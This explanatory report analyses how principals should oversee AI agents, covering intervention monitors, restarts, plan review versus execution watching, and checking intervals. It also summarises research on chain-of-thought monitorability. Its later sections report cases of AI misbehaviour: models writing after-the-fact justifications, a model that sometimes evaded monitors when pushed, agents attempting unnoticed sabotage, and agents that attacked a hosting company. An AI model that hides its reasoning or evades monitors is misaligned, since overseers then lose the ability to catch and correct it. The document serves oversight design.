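The calculation assumes that the agent causes no harm while it waits and that a safe run resumes unaffected. Experiments in *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to doubt that agents always cope well with interruption. The researchers trained a small AI model to predict when an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful case, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning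 to what the agent read.

These interventions cut the success rate of an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39% on questions that require combining several facts. An agent using GLM-4.7 started at 70% and lost at most about 4 percentage points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded immediately if left alone. A single undo could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search.

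Vasudev and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, and the disruption rate as the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate is higher than the disruption rate divided by the sum of the recovery and disruption rates. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, recovery was about 12% and disruption about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points. The researchers recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it.

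These experiments didn't test a silent pause, but it should be less disruptive than an undo or a warning. In the file store, pausing would still be worthwhile if the principal had to stop some runs because they failed to resume, as long as this happened to fewer than about 35% of the safe runs it interrupted.

### Does starting again help?

For many software tasks, the fallback after stopping an agent is another attempt by the same agent. That attempt may fail as well, so stopping can do more harm than it seems to, even though nobody has to do the work by hand.

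Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. In one comparison, they simulated stopping runs after 20,000 tokens if a predictor rated them in the less promising half, then replacing each with another recorded attempt at the same task. The stopped run and its replacement shared a budget of 75,000 tokens. This lowered the success rate in all four cases, for example from 46.2% to 41.5% and from 28.7% to 20.7%. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget, stopping threshold and agent, letting the run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

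The shared budget explains part of this, and the predictor's limits explain much of the rest. It had some ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones, but it did no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. A task's difficulty is a poor reason to restart, because the task will be just as hard for the next attempt. Restarting helps when an attempt has gone wrong in a way that another probably wouldn't, and the first 20,000 tokens gave almost no sign of that.

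Wang and colleagues report more encouraging results when the agent can access the interrupted run's edits on its new attempt. With the monitor set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting from scratch raised the Qwen3.6-27B agent's success rate from 66.6% to only 66.8%. Letting the agent inspect the old edits and use or discard them raised it to 71.8%. Of the runs that the monitor had wrongly interrupted, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% when the edits were available.

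The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues gave each replacement a fresh budget. Keeping the edits increased total token use by 43.8% over running each task once, compared with 18.2% for restarting from scratch. But both studies found little or no benefit in throwing everything away and trying again.

### Why an accurate monitor can still do harm

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive a formula for what a restart monitor adds. Let *s* be the chance that the current attempt succeeds if left alone, and *r* the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. The monitor flags a share *d* of the attempts that would fail and a share *f* of those that would succeed. If every alarm triggers a restart, the success rate changes by

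(1 − *s*)*dr* − *sf*(1 − *r*).

The first part covers attempts that would have failed, but that the monitor stops and whose replacements succeed. The second covers attempts that would have succeeded, but that the monitor stops and whose replacements fail. The sum is positive only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than the flagged attempts would have been if left alone. The formula assumes that the monitor uses none of the budget and that the restart is clean and independent of the first attempt.

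Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and a monitor catches 90% of failures with a 10% false alarm rate. The monitor is right about 90% of attempts, but its value depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds after a restart. If fresh attempts never succeed, using the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it makes no difference, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it adds 35 points. These are calculations by Jain and Vedam, not measurements of a real monitor.

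Even the 35-point gain overstates the monitor's value. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time and current ones 50%, the principal could gain 30 points by restarting every attempt without a monitor. The monitor adds only 5 points to that, and a perfect one would add 10. As with reading a plan, the right comparison is with the best choice the principal could make without looking.

Jain and Vedam also experimented with 194 agent runs on 19 issues from SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. They checked the agent's code with hidden tests after every action, so they knew when it first solved the issue. They didn't train a monitor. Their simplest rule was to abandon an attempt that hadn't succeeded after 16 calls to the AI model and use the remaining 14 for a new one. They compared this with letting one attempt use all 30 calls.

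| Agent's model and issues | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 issues | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 issues | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 further issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder issues | 4% | 0% | −4 |

They had chosen the 16-call limit because it worked best for Luna on the first seven issues, but the gain on those issues came from a single run. By the 16th call, every attempt at five of the issues had succeeded. No attempt at the sixth ever succeeded. On the seventh, four of the five attempts had succeeded within 14 calls, and the fifth was still running and eventually failed. The calculation counts replacing that run as a gain of four-fifths of a success, which is 2.29% of the 35 attempts (five on each of seven issues).

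DeepSeek's model solved many of the same issues but usually needed more than 16 calls, so the rule cut off attempts that would have succeeded. On the seven further issues, Luna had always finished before the limit. On the five harder ones, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and the rule would have stopped that attempt too. Over all 19 issues, restarting lowered Luna's success rate by 0.21 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.21 to a gain of 2.53.

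Other ways of rescuing a failing run did no better. Jain and Vedam gave Luna 60 calls on four issues it had previously failed to solve, but none of the 20 attempts succeeded after call 30. The software ended 17 of them because the agent stopped producing valid commands. Jain and Vedam then tried clearing the agent's conversation at that point but keeping its files. No runs ended because of invalid commands after this change, but none of the 20 succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. Combining the code from failed attempts solved no issues in 19 tries, and showing the failed attempts to a new agent solved none in four.

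Finally, they asked whether their data could justify an individual decision to restart or continue. They looked at six points in each of 130 runs, separately for every issue and model, which gave 103 comparisons in which at least one attempt was still running. For each comparison, they calculated a range of plausible success rates for continuing and another for restarting, and they certified a choice only if the ranges didn't overlap. They set the ranges wide enough to give at least a 95% chance that every certified choice would be correct. They could not certify a choice in any of the 103 comparisons.

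Continuing and restarting may still have differed in quality, because there were only five attempts per issue and model, and sometimes only one was still running. With this method, it would take 90 failures and no successes to show that a success rate was below 10%. The large loss with DeepSeek's model is visible because it combines results from several issues.

The experiments cover one code library, two models and one kind of agent software, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other work. The formula doesn't depend on those details. Based on it, a company can ask a monitor vendor how often the next attempt succeeds after an alarm, as well as how often the alarm is right.

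### Repair, replan or abandon

Stopping the agent in the file store loses 30 hours if the company gives up on it and does the work by hand. The company might instead correct the plan and let the agent continue. Suppose that adding an exception for the accounts folder takes 6 hours, including the interruption, and removes the danger. The threshold for acting on an alarm then falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The alarm that was right 15.4% of the time is now worth acting on without any investigation, for a net gain of about 0.55 hours per run.

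Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out which of these three responses is best when a plan breaks midway. Repairing keeps the parts that still work and costs more the deeper the damage goes, while replanning from scratch costs the same at any depth. Abandoning the goal includes handing it to a person, as in the file-store fallback. In the model, the agent should repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage. If a new plan isn't worth its cost, the agent should repair the damage if that is worthwhile and otherwise abandon the goal.

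The damage from a failed step depends on how the plan's steps are connected, because every later step that relied on the failed one needs checking. In a plan of 30 steps where each depends on the one before, a failure at a random step puts an average of 15.5 steps in doubt, including the failed one. If the plan has three separate chains of ten steps, the average is 5.5, and if all the steps are independent, it is 1. An agent that finishes one folder before opening the next should therefore be easier to interrupt and correct than one that moves everything before sorting it. Tewari counts every dependent step as damaged, so these figures are upper limits when another step can replace the failed one.

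Changing a plan can also disrupt the work of people who rely on it. A manager may have approved it, or the accounts department may have arranged its week around it. If this disruption is given no cost, Tewari's illustrative numbers make repair better than replanning until about 32% of the plan is damaged. Adding a cost of 0.25 for each changed step, when producing a new plan costs 3, raises the limit to about 65%. As AI models make new plans easier to produce, disruption to other people becomes the main reason to keep an old one.

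Repairs can accumulate, however. Tewari assumes that each one makes the plan more awkward to run and calls the result patch debt. An agent may be right to keep a patched plan that it would never choose when starting afresh, because switching has its own disadvantages. If the debt grows large enough, it becomes better to rebuild the whole plan the next time something breaks.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, offers a theory and ran no new experiments with agents. The paper's computer checks confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they don't test whether the costs of real repairs behave this way. Tewari does cite a 2026 test of travel-planning agents in which no single strategy was always best. Replanning beat the leading repair method only when several disruptions coincided and the agent used the strongest model.

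In this theory, diagnosing the damage before choosing a response has value only if the damage might be on either side of the point at which the best response changes. Suppose a pause has confirmed that the file-store plan is risky, and that repairing it will take either 5 hours or 50, with equal probability. Without a diagnosis, repair takes 27.5 hours on average, slightly better than the 30-hour stop. With a diagnosis, the company can repair in the 5-hour case and stop in the 50-hour case, which takes 17.5 hours on average. It should therefore spend up to 10 hours on the diagnosis if necessary.

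If the repair would take either 40 or 60 hours, the company is just as unsure whether the damage is light or severe, but it should stop in both cases. Measuring the damage would only delay the employees who have to go through the folders.

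## Should the principal watch the plan, the execution or both?

If an agent's plan reveals every risk and the agent follows it, there is no reason to watch the execution. The file-store company loses an average of 1 + 20*p* hours with a reader who recognises every risky plan, and 4 + 30*p* hours with an equally good watcher. Reading therefore saves 3 + 10*p* hours, which is positive for every *p*. The same holds for any task where reading takes less time than watching and refusing a plan loses less time than stopping a run.

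Doing both would be worse than only reading the plan. After a perfect reading, only safe runs remain, so the watcher would spend 4 hours on each and never step in. Watching the execution can be worth the time only if it catches risks that weren't visible in the plan or that the reader missed.

### What a plan leaves out

A run can go wrong even if the plan is sound. According to Zhu and Cai, an agent that has chosen a sensible goal must still fill in the details of each command correctly, notice when its observations are incomplete or misleading, keep track of the current state, and stop for the right reason.

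Suppose the file-store agent plans to delete duplicates from the "Drafts" folder. The plan is safe, but the agent could enter the parent folder's path by mistake and delete files from there too. Nobody could find this error by reading the plan, because the agent would make it during execution.

Circumstances can also change after approval. By the time the run starts, a new employee may be working in a folder that was abandoned when the agent wrote its plan. Or the agent may depart from the plan. If deleting duplicates frees too little space, it might move on to folders that aren't in the plan.

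Some of these problems can be addressed with less effort than watching the run takes. The company can start the run soon after approving the plan, so that less changes in between, and software can block commands that affect folders outside an approved list. A watcher is most useful for problems that nobody thought to write a rule for.

If a quarter of all risky runs go wrong in ways that the plan doesn't show, even a principal who reads plans perfectly will catch only 75% of risky runs by reading them.

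### The best policy at each level of risk

Suppose the reader recognises 60% of risky plans and the watcher 90%, and neither ever flags a safe one. A plan counts as risky here if carrying it out would cause the loss, whether or not the written version shows it. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so the watcher catches 90% of the risky plans that got past the reader. These rates are only for illustration. The average losses are:

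- **Plan check:** 1 + 52*p* hours, as before.
- **Execution watch:** 4 + 37*p* hours. Of the risky plans, 90% lead to a 30-hour stop and 10% to the 100-hour loss, an average of 37 hours.
- **Both in sequence:** 5 + 24.4*p* hours. The reader sends 60% of risky plans to the 20-hour fallback, and the other 40% lose 37 hours on average under the watch. That comes to 26.8*p*, but the watcher doesn't have to spend 4 hours on the plans that the reader refused, which saves 2.4*p*.

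| Chance the plan is risky | Run unseen | Plan check | Execution watch | Both | Refuse unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 27 | 22.5 | 17.2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 24.5 | 20 |

As the risk rises, the best policy changes from running the plan without monitoring to reading the plan, then to both reading it and watching its execution, and finally to rejecting it unread. The exact risk ranges are below, along with the best choice for a company that can monitor either the plan or the execution but not both.

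| Chance the plan is risky | Best policy | Best policy with at most one look |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.021 | Run unseen | Run unseen |
| 0.021 to 0.145 | Plan check | Plan check |
| 0.145 to 0.2 | Both | Plan check |
| 0.2 to 0.43 | Both | Execution watch |
| 0.43 to 0.615 | Both | Refuse unread |
| Above 0.615 | Refuse unread | Refuse unread |

The principal can wait until the plan has passed the check before deciding whether to watch the run. Watching a risky run saves 63 hours on average (90% of the 70-hour difference between stopping it and letting it finish), so watching is worth the 4 hours if the plan still has more than about a 6.3% chance of being risky. At *p* = 0.1, a plan that passes has a 4% chance of being risky, so the principal can let it run unwatched. At *p* = 0.2, the chance is 9%, and watching is worthwhile.

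Checking the plan and watching the execution can be valuable together even when neither is worth anything alone. At *p* = 0.5, the company loses 20 hours if it refuses every plan, 27 if it uses only the plan check, and 22.5 if it uses only the watch. If it uses both, it loses 17.2 hours, which is 2.8 fewer than if it refuses. The plan check lowers the chance of a risky plan from 50% to 29%, which is too high to run the plan unwatched but low enough to run it with someone watching.

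Watching the execution without reading the plan is never the best policy in this example. If the principal watches, a risky plan loses 41 hours on average, including the watcher's time, while refusing it would lose 20. Reading the plan first takes one hour and catches 60% of risky plans, so it saves an average of 12.6*p* hours, where *p* is the probability that a plan is risky. Reading before watching is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.08. Below that, reading without watching loses fewer hours than watching without reading.

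This depends on the plan being quick to read. If reading took more than about 1.8 hours, watching the run without reading the plan would be best for some values of *p*. If it took 3 hours, those values would be from about 0.07 to 0.24. Skipping the reading may be sensible when the plan is long and the run is short.

### When only one look is possible

A company with one reviewer may have to choose between reading the plan and watching the execution. In 100 jobs with a 30% chance of a risky plan, the reviewer would miss 12 of the 30 risky plans by reading and 3 by watching. Catching nine more risky plans avoids 900 hours of loss. But watching takes 300 hours longer than reading, and stopping 27 runs at a loss of 30 hours each loses 450 hours more than refusing 18 plans at a loss of 20 hours each. Watching therefore saves a net 150 hours compared with reading, or 1.5 hours per job.

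The advantage is small, and the time lost by stopping midway can easily remove it. In the example, stopping midway loses 10 hours more than refusing. If the difference were more than about 17.5 hours, at every *p* either the plan check or refusal would be better than watching.

Watching both the plan and the execution remains the best policy for some values of *p* even when stopping loses much more time, up to about 56 hours more than refusing. The reader has already removed 60% of the risky plans, so the watcher has far fewer runs to interrupt.

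### When both looks miss the same plans

If the reader and the watcher miss risky plans independently, 4% of those plans get past both. If the reader also misses every plan that the watcher misses, 10% get past both, and the average loss rises to 5 + 28.6*p*. Doing both is then best when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.52, a narrower range than the 0.145 to 0.615 for independent misses. At *p* = 0.3, the overlap adds only about 1.3 hours to the average loss per job.

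The effect is modest because a watcher who catches 90% of all risky plans must still catch at least three-quarters of those the reader missed. A more serious problem is that the 90% figure may not apply to the company's own runs. Suppose a vendor tested the watcher on blatant faults, such as an agent wiping a whole drive. The reader would refuse most plans with such faults anyway, and the watcher might do much worse on the subtler ones that remain.

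Whether to both read the plan and watch the execution depends on the share of risky plans the watcher catches among those the reader has approved. In the example, doing both is never the best policy if that share is below about 31%. A company deciding whether to add a watcher should therefore test the watcher on approved plans.

The person who reviews the plan and the person who watches the execution can miss the same problem, just as two plan reviewers can, especially if one person does both jobs. Someone who only checks that the execution follows the approved plan will also miss any mistakes in the plan itself.

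It helps to give the reader and the watcher different jobs. The reader can judge whether the plan is a good idea, while the watcher looks for wrong folders, recently edited files and actions the plan didn't mention. In the best case, each would catch everything the other missed. The average loss would then be 5 + 21.6*p*, and doing both would be best when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.69.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a similar division. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would lose the time she hoped to save if she reviewed every message, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a breach of confidentiality too late. They suggest that she set rules, values and limits before the agent starts, including the conditions under which it must hand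 a decision back to her. She intervenes during the run when one of these conditions is met, and revises the rules afterwards.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and no measurements, but we can use the file store to estimate what such a scheme could save. Suppose the approved plan lists the folders the agent may touch, and software pauses the run whenever the agent tries to go outside them. The watcher needs only 1 hour instead of 4. Even if this narrower watch caught only half of the risky plans that the reader approved, adding it would be worthwhile above *p* = 0.07. Above about 0.23, the full 4-hour watch would be better because it misses fewer of those risky plans.

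### A written plan and a reasoning trace

Many AI models generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text in which the model works through a problem before answering or acting. A reasoning trace is different from a written plan, though the two are easy to confuse. A plan is a proposal to the principal, who can ask for more detail, approve it and later compare the agent's actions with it. The trace is a by-product of the agent's work that continues throughout the run, and nobody has approved it.

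A trace of the agent's reasoning can help the principal both when checking the plan and when watching the run. The plan might include "delete unused files" while the trace shows that the agent is only guessing which files are unused. During the run, another folder might appear in the trace before the agent sends the command to delete it, whereas a log of completed actions would show the deletion only after the files were gone. An earlier warning makes stopping more likely and reduces the time lost by it. If stopping lost 22 hours instead of 30, watching alone would become more valuable than the plan check at *p* = 0.135 instead of 0.2.

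But the agent may not act as its trace suggests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this problem from whether a person can follow the reasoning, because a model might plan a safe response and still produce a harmful one. According to the same paper, a trace can be expected to contain incriminating reasoning only if the harmful action requires reasoning. Deleting a folder takes one short command, so an agent might do it with little visible reasoning.

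A trace can also misrepresent how the model reached its decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe models that settle on an answer early and then generate a plausible justification for it. In other cases the model needs the extra computation from generating the text, but the words don't reflect what it computed.

Researchers look for justifications made up afterwards by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. They test whether the model depends on the reasoning by altering the trace and checking whether performance drops. Davies and Bearman recommend reporting a set of such tests because no single one detects every kind of failure.

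Some traces are hard to read. In one report on agents' misbehaviour, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to excerpts of the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the score after being calibrated against human ratings.

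The company that uses an agent may not be able to see the full trace. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend access for outside evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but not for every customer. A file-store company would probably have to rely on the written plan, the log of actions and whatever monitoring the vendor provides.

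### What the tests on AI models show

Researchers measure how much the reasoning adds by giving one monitor only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning and a third both, then comparing how well they detect misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI first included this comparison in a standard model release with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that it bases its monitoring tests on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues. Google DeepMind also reports all three conditions. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning in a test where agents try to carry out sabotage unnoticed.

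Developers use such different tasks, conditions and measures that their results are hard to compare, and none of those results includes a detection rate that could directly replace the 60% or 90% in the example. A small difference between the monitors could mean either that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitors have become better at judging actions alone.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse with actions alone than with the reasoning or with all messages. Looped models repeat some of their internal computation, which lets them do more work without writing it out. The paper examined selected responses from a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run with 4, 6 and 8 loops on the same prompts, which contained a cue that could influence the answer. In several examples with more loops, the final answer became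 shorter and stopped mentioning the cue, though the reasoning still mentioned it.

These examples show how a monitor that sees only actions can have too little evidence, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and don't claim they are representative. The only "action" here was the final answer to a question. A log of an agent's deletions would contain much more evidence, so watching actions alone could be less of a disadvantage in the file store.

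Reasoning traces may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths even for monitors with the full context, so seeing the actions as well as the reasoning evidently didn't make up for the loss.

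*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the system card distinguishes tests that left alone the signals the model gives its monitors from tests that gave it an incentive to evade them. When pushed to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. It is also better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. Astra won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything, and OpenAI says it is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

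Astra's results don't show what is happening to AI models in general. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's earlier models but still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. In internal audits, Anthropic still finds reasoning that doesn't reflect what the model did, though less of it in more powerful models. These are all developers' assessments of their own products.

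In the file-store example, suppose less revealing reasoning reduced the watcher's detection rate from 90% to 60%. Watching only the execution would then lose 4 + 58*p* hours, which is worse than checking only the plan at every *p*. Doing both would be best only when *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.46. In that range, the watcher would still catch some errors that weren't in the plan, but there would be less reason to use one.

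A safer agent may also need less monitoring. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If that meant *p* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the file-store company could stop watching the execution and keep only the plan check. But if the monitor that raised the flags relies on the agent's reasoning, the number of flags could have fallen partly because the reasoning revealed less. A company would need other evidence about the agent's behaviour before using the lower value of *p*.

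OpenAI has added automated monitoring of execution to all external use of Astra that involves tools, and says this takes a significant amount of compute. It has also said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the monitor had been running. That is the developer's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that OpenAI considers the agents' traces worth monitoring even as they become less informative.

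### The same choice in economics

Economists distinguish input monitoring, which checks what someone does, from output monitoring, which checks the result. Wittman wrote about the choice between them in 1977. Checking the plan and watching the execution are both input monitoring. In the file store, output monitoring would mean waiting for the accounts department to complain that its templates are gone.

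Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains why checking only after harm occurs can be cheaper than checking in advance. He imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000, reducing the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, and an authority that inspects every restaurant spends that on each one. If a court instead checks only after a fire and makes restaurants without sprinklers pay for the damage, owners will install them to avoid an expected bill of $4,000. Fires then happen in 1% of restaurants, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

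Shavell assumes that checks are always accurate, that they cost the same before and after a fire, and that the restaurant can afford the damages. He notes that inspection may be better when these conditions don't hold. An AI agent can't compensate the company for its files, so waiting is attractive only if the company can recover them some other way.

The holding folder for deleted files could make that possible. Suppose a risky plan then loses the company only 30 hours, 10 to restore the files and 20 to do the cleanup by hand. The 60% plan check would be worthwhile only above *p* = 0.17, compared with 0.021 before. Even if the folder also reduced the loss from stopping to 25 hours, each stop would save just 5 hours, so watching would never be worthwhile. The company could usually let the agent run and wait for complaints, if the folder kept the templates until January.

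*Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) identifies a different disadvantage of waiting for the result. It compares monitoring an agent while it acts with auditing it after seeing how the project turned out. If the principal can commit to a checking policy, auditing can never be worse, because she can always ignore the project's result. But if she decides case by case, she has little reason to audit after a success, so an agent that shirks and gets lucky will go undetected.

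For example, suppose working costs the agent 10 and always succeeds, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 40 to the principal. If she audits only failures, she catches a shirker half the time, so she must offer 20 to make working worthwhile, and she earns 20. Strausz's formulas imply that if she monitors instead and each check costs 2, she can offer 10, check every time and earn 26 on average, even though the agent still shirks a fifth of the time. If each check costs 6, monitoring earns her about 18, so auditing is better.

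*On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies* (Cont, 2001) finds a related trade-off, in which an early signal lets the principal adjust the agreement with the agent, while a late one, from an audit, can justify a punishment. Auditing is best when courts will enforce strong punishments.

Baum and colleagues warn against applying such models directly to AI agents, which don't have interests that a principal can align through pay. But a reassuring plan, much like a recent success, gives the principal less reason to look again. At *p* = 0.1, the principal is right not to watch the execution after the plan passes, as long as the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

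Before-the-fact and after-the-fact controls are often used together. For instance, American drug makers have to test a new medicine before they can sell it and are still liable if it harms someone. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that this can be efficient. A firm that doesn't know what standard a court will apply may take too much or too little care, and a safety rule can correct for that. But they conclude that the rule should be less strict than it would have to be on its own, because liability already gives the firm a reason to take care.

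The file store follows the same pattern for a simpler reason. If nobody can watch the run, the company should refuse any plan with more than a 20% chance of being risky, but if someone can, it should refuse only those above 43%. A plan that has passed the reader but still has a 30% chance of being risky should therefore run under observation, at an average loss of 15.1 hours instead of the 20 lost by refusing. If the watcher becomes unavailable and the run goes ahead anyway, the average loss is 30 hours.

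## How often, and at which points, should a long run be checked?

Watching the file-store agent clean up takes 4 hours, but nobody can continuously watch an agent that works for weeks. Instead, the principal can periodically review what the agent has done since the last check and correct anything that has gone wrong.

Suppose the company keeps using the agent to file new documents as they arrive. Occasionally the agent develops a fault, such as putting invoices in the wrong folder, and repeats it until someone notices. Checking more often takes more staff time but leaves fewer errors to correct.

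### The interval rule

Let *c* be the cost of a check, λ the average number of faults that arise per hour of running, and *d* the damage each fault does per hour until someone catches it. If the company checks every *T* hours, checking costs *c*/*T* per hour. A fault can start at any point between two checks, so on average it continues for half an interval and does *dT*/2 of damage. With λ faults per hour, the total cost per hour is

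*c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and increases the damage. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*d*)).

*Inspection Policies*, a book chapter on maintenance, derives this rule for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. The chapter points out that the formula for how often a business should reorder stock has the same form.

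Suppose a check takes 1 hour of staff time, a fault arises once in 200 hours on average (λ = 0.005), and each fault creates 4 hours of staff work for every hour it continues. The company should then check every 10 hours. Checks and damage would each take up 0.1 hours of staff time per hour of running, or 40 hours in total over a 200-hour run. If nobody checked until the end of that run, the expected damage would be about 294 hours of staff work, even counting only the first fault.

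If faults were four times as frequent, the best interval would halve to 5 hours and the total cost would double to 0.4 per hour. Because the best interval varies inversely with the square root of the fault rate, a company that misjudges the rate by a factor of four will check only twice or half as often as it should. At the original fault rate, that means checking every 5 or every 20 hours, and either costs 0.25 per hour, only a quarter more than the best interval.

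An unreliable checker should look more often. Suppose each check has a 60% chance of finding a fault, even one that earlier checks missed. A fault then lasts 1.17 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval falls to about 6.5 hours, and the total cost rises to about 0.31 per hour. More frequent checks don't help with a fault that the checker would never recognise.

### How accurate is the rule?

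The rule is an approximation that works when a fault is unlikely to arise within any one interval. In the example, the exact condition in *Inspection Policies* gives 9.9 hours instead of 10.

Kamins (1960), in the RAND Corporation report *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the interval between checks that gives the most readiness for the money. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, objected that the approximation Kamins used had severely limited validity, and solved a similar problem exactly. Baker's example is a machine that earns $1,000 a day, breaks down once in 100 days on average, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to repair.

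The best inspection interval for this machine is 4.66 days, and the square-root rule gives 4.47. Inspecting every 4.66 days earns an average of $906 a day, compared with $845 for daily inspections and $894 for inspections every ten days. If breakdowns are twice as frequent, Baker's interval falls to 3.41 days and the rule's to 3.16.

The rule fails when checks are very expensive. At $90,000 per inspection, Baker's best interval is 468 days, but the rule gives 134 days. The machine would probably have broken down well before day 134, so the rule's assumption that faults are rare no longer holds.

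Baker also found, to his surprise, that machines should be inspected less often when repairs are more expensive. If a repair cost $50,000, his table would give an inspection interval of about 6.5 days. A broken machine can't break again, so finding breakdowns later means paying for fewer repairs. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can make new mistakes before an old one is corrected.

### Saving work, and faults that become more frequent

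Computer engineers use the same rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state. After a crash, the computer must redo everything since the last save, so each hour between the save and the crash adds one hour of repeated work, and *d* is 1. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) calls the rule Young's formula. It is a good first approximation for any pattern of errors, and a delay in detecting them doesn't change it if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), Young ignored the time needed to restart and recover, and Daly later added it.

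If saving a copy of the file store took 0.1 hours, an agent with one fault in 200 hours should save about every 6.3 hours. The company would still need to check the agent's work, because a copy made after the agent starts misfiling invoices contains the misfiled invoices. It should keep at least the copy from the last check that found no errors.

The rule also assumes a constant fault rate. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* handles a changing rate by assuming that checks are frequent enough to be described by a continuous density. If the damage grows in proportion to the time a fault goes unnoticed, the number of checks per hour should be proportional to the square root of the current fault rate. An agent whose fault rate quadruples towards the end of a run should therefore be checked twice as often at that stage.

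*Inspection Policies* gives a worked example for a part that wears out. In the best schedule, the second gap between checks is half as long as the first, and the fourteenth is less than a quarter as long.

### Checking in order to steer

A supervisor may check a process to adjust it, even if nothing has gone wrong. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gives a procedure for deciding how long to wait between samples when the supervisor resets the controls after each one, using the best information available. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, which means working out what a sample is worth before taking it. The calculations for reading a plan do the same, but here the information goes out of date.

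Suppose conditions drift at random, and the loss from an outdated setting grows in proportion to the time since the last sample. The average loss is then proportional to the interval between samples, just as the damage from undetected faults is, so the best interval again follows a square-root rule. If the loss grows four times as fast, the supervisor should wait half as long. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, people tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best.

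### Checking what a later step relies on

The interval rule does not depend on what the agent is about to do. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) treats monitoring as a choice of which preconditions to check and when. A precondition is something that must be true for a step to work. Checking every precondition constantly would use a lot of resources, but an agent that discovers a failure only when a step goes wrong may have few good options left.

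In Boutilier's example, a traveller is going from A to C through B. The road from B to C may become impassable, and the traveller can pay to find out before leaving A or on reaching B. If the road is closed, a traveller who learns this at A can take the best alternative route from there, and one who learns it at B can still take a detour. A traveller who never checks drives into the obstruction and has to find a way out.

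If reports are always correct, the value of checking at B is

Pr(B) × (value of the repaired plan − value after failure).

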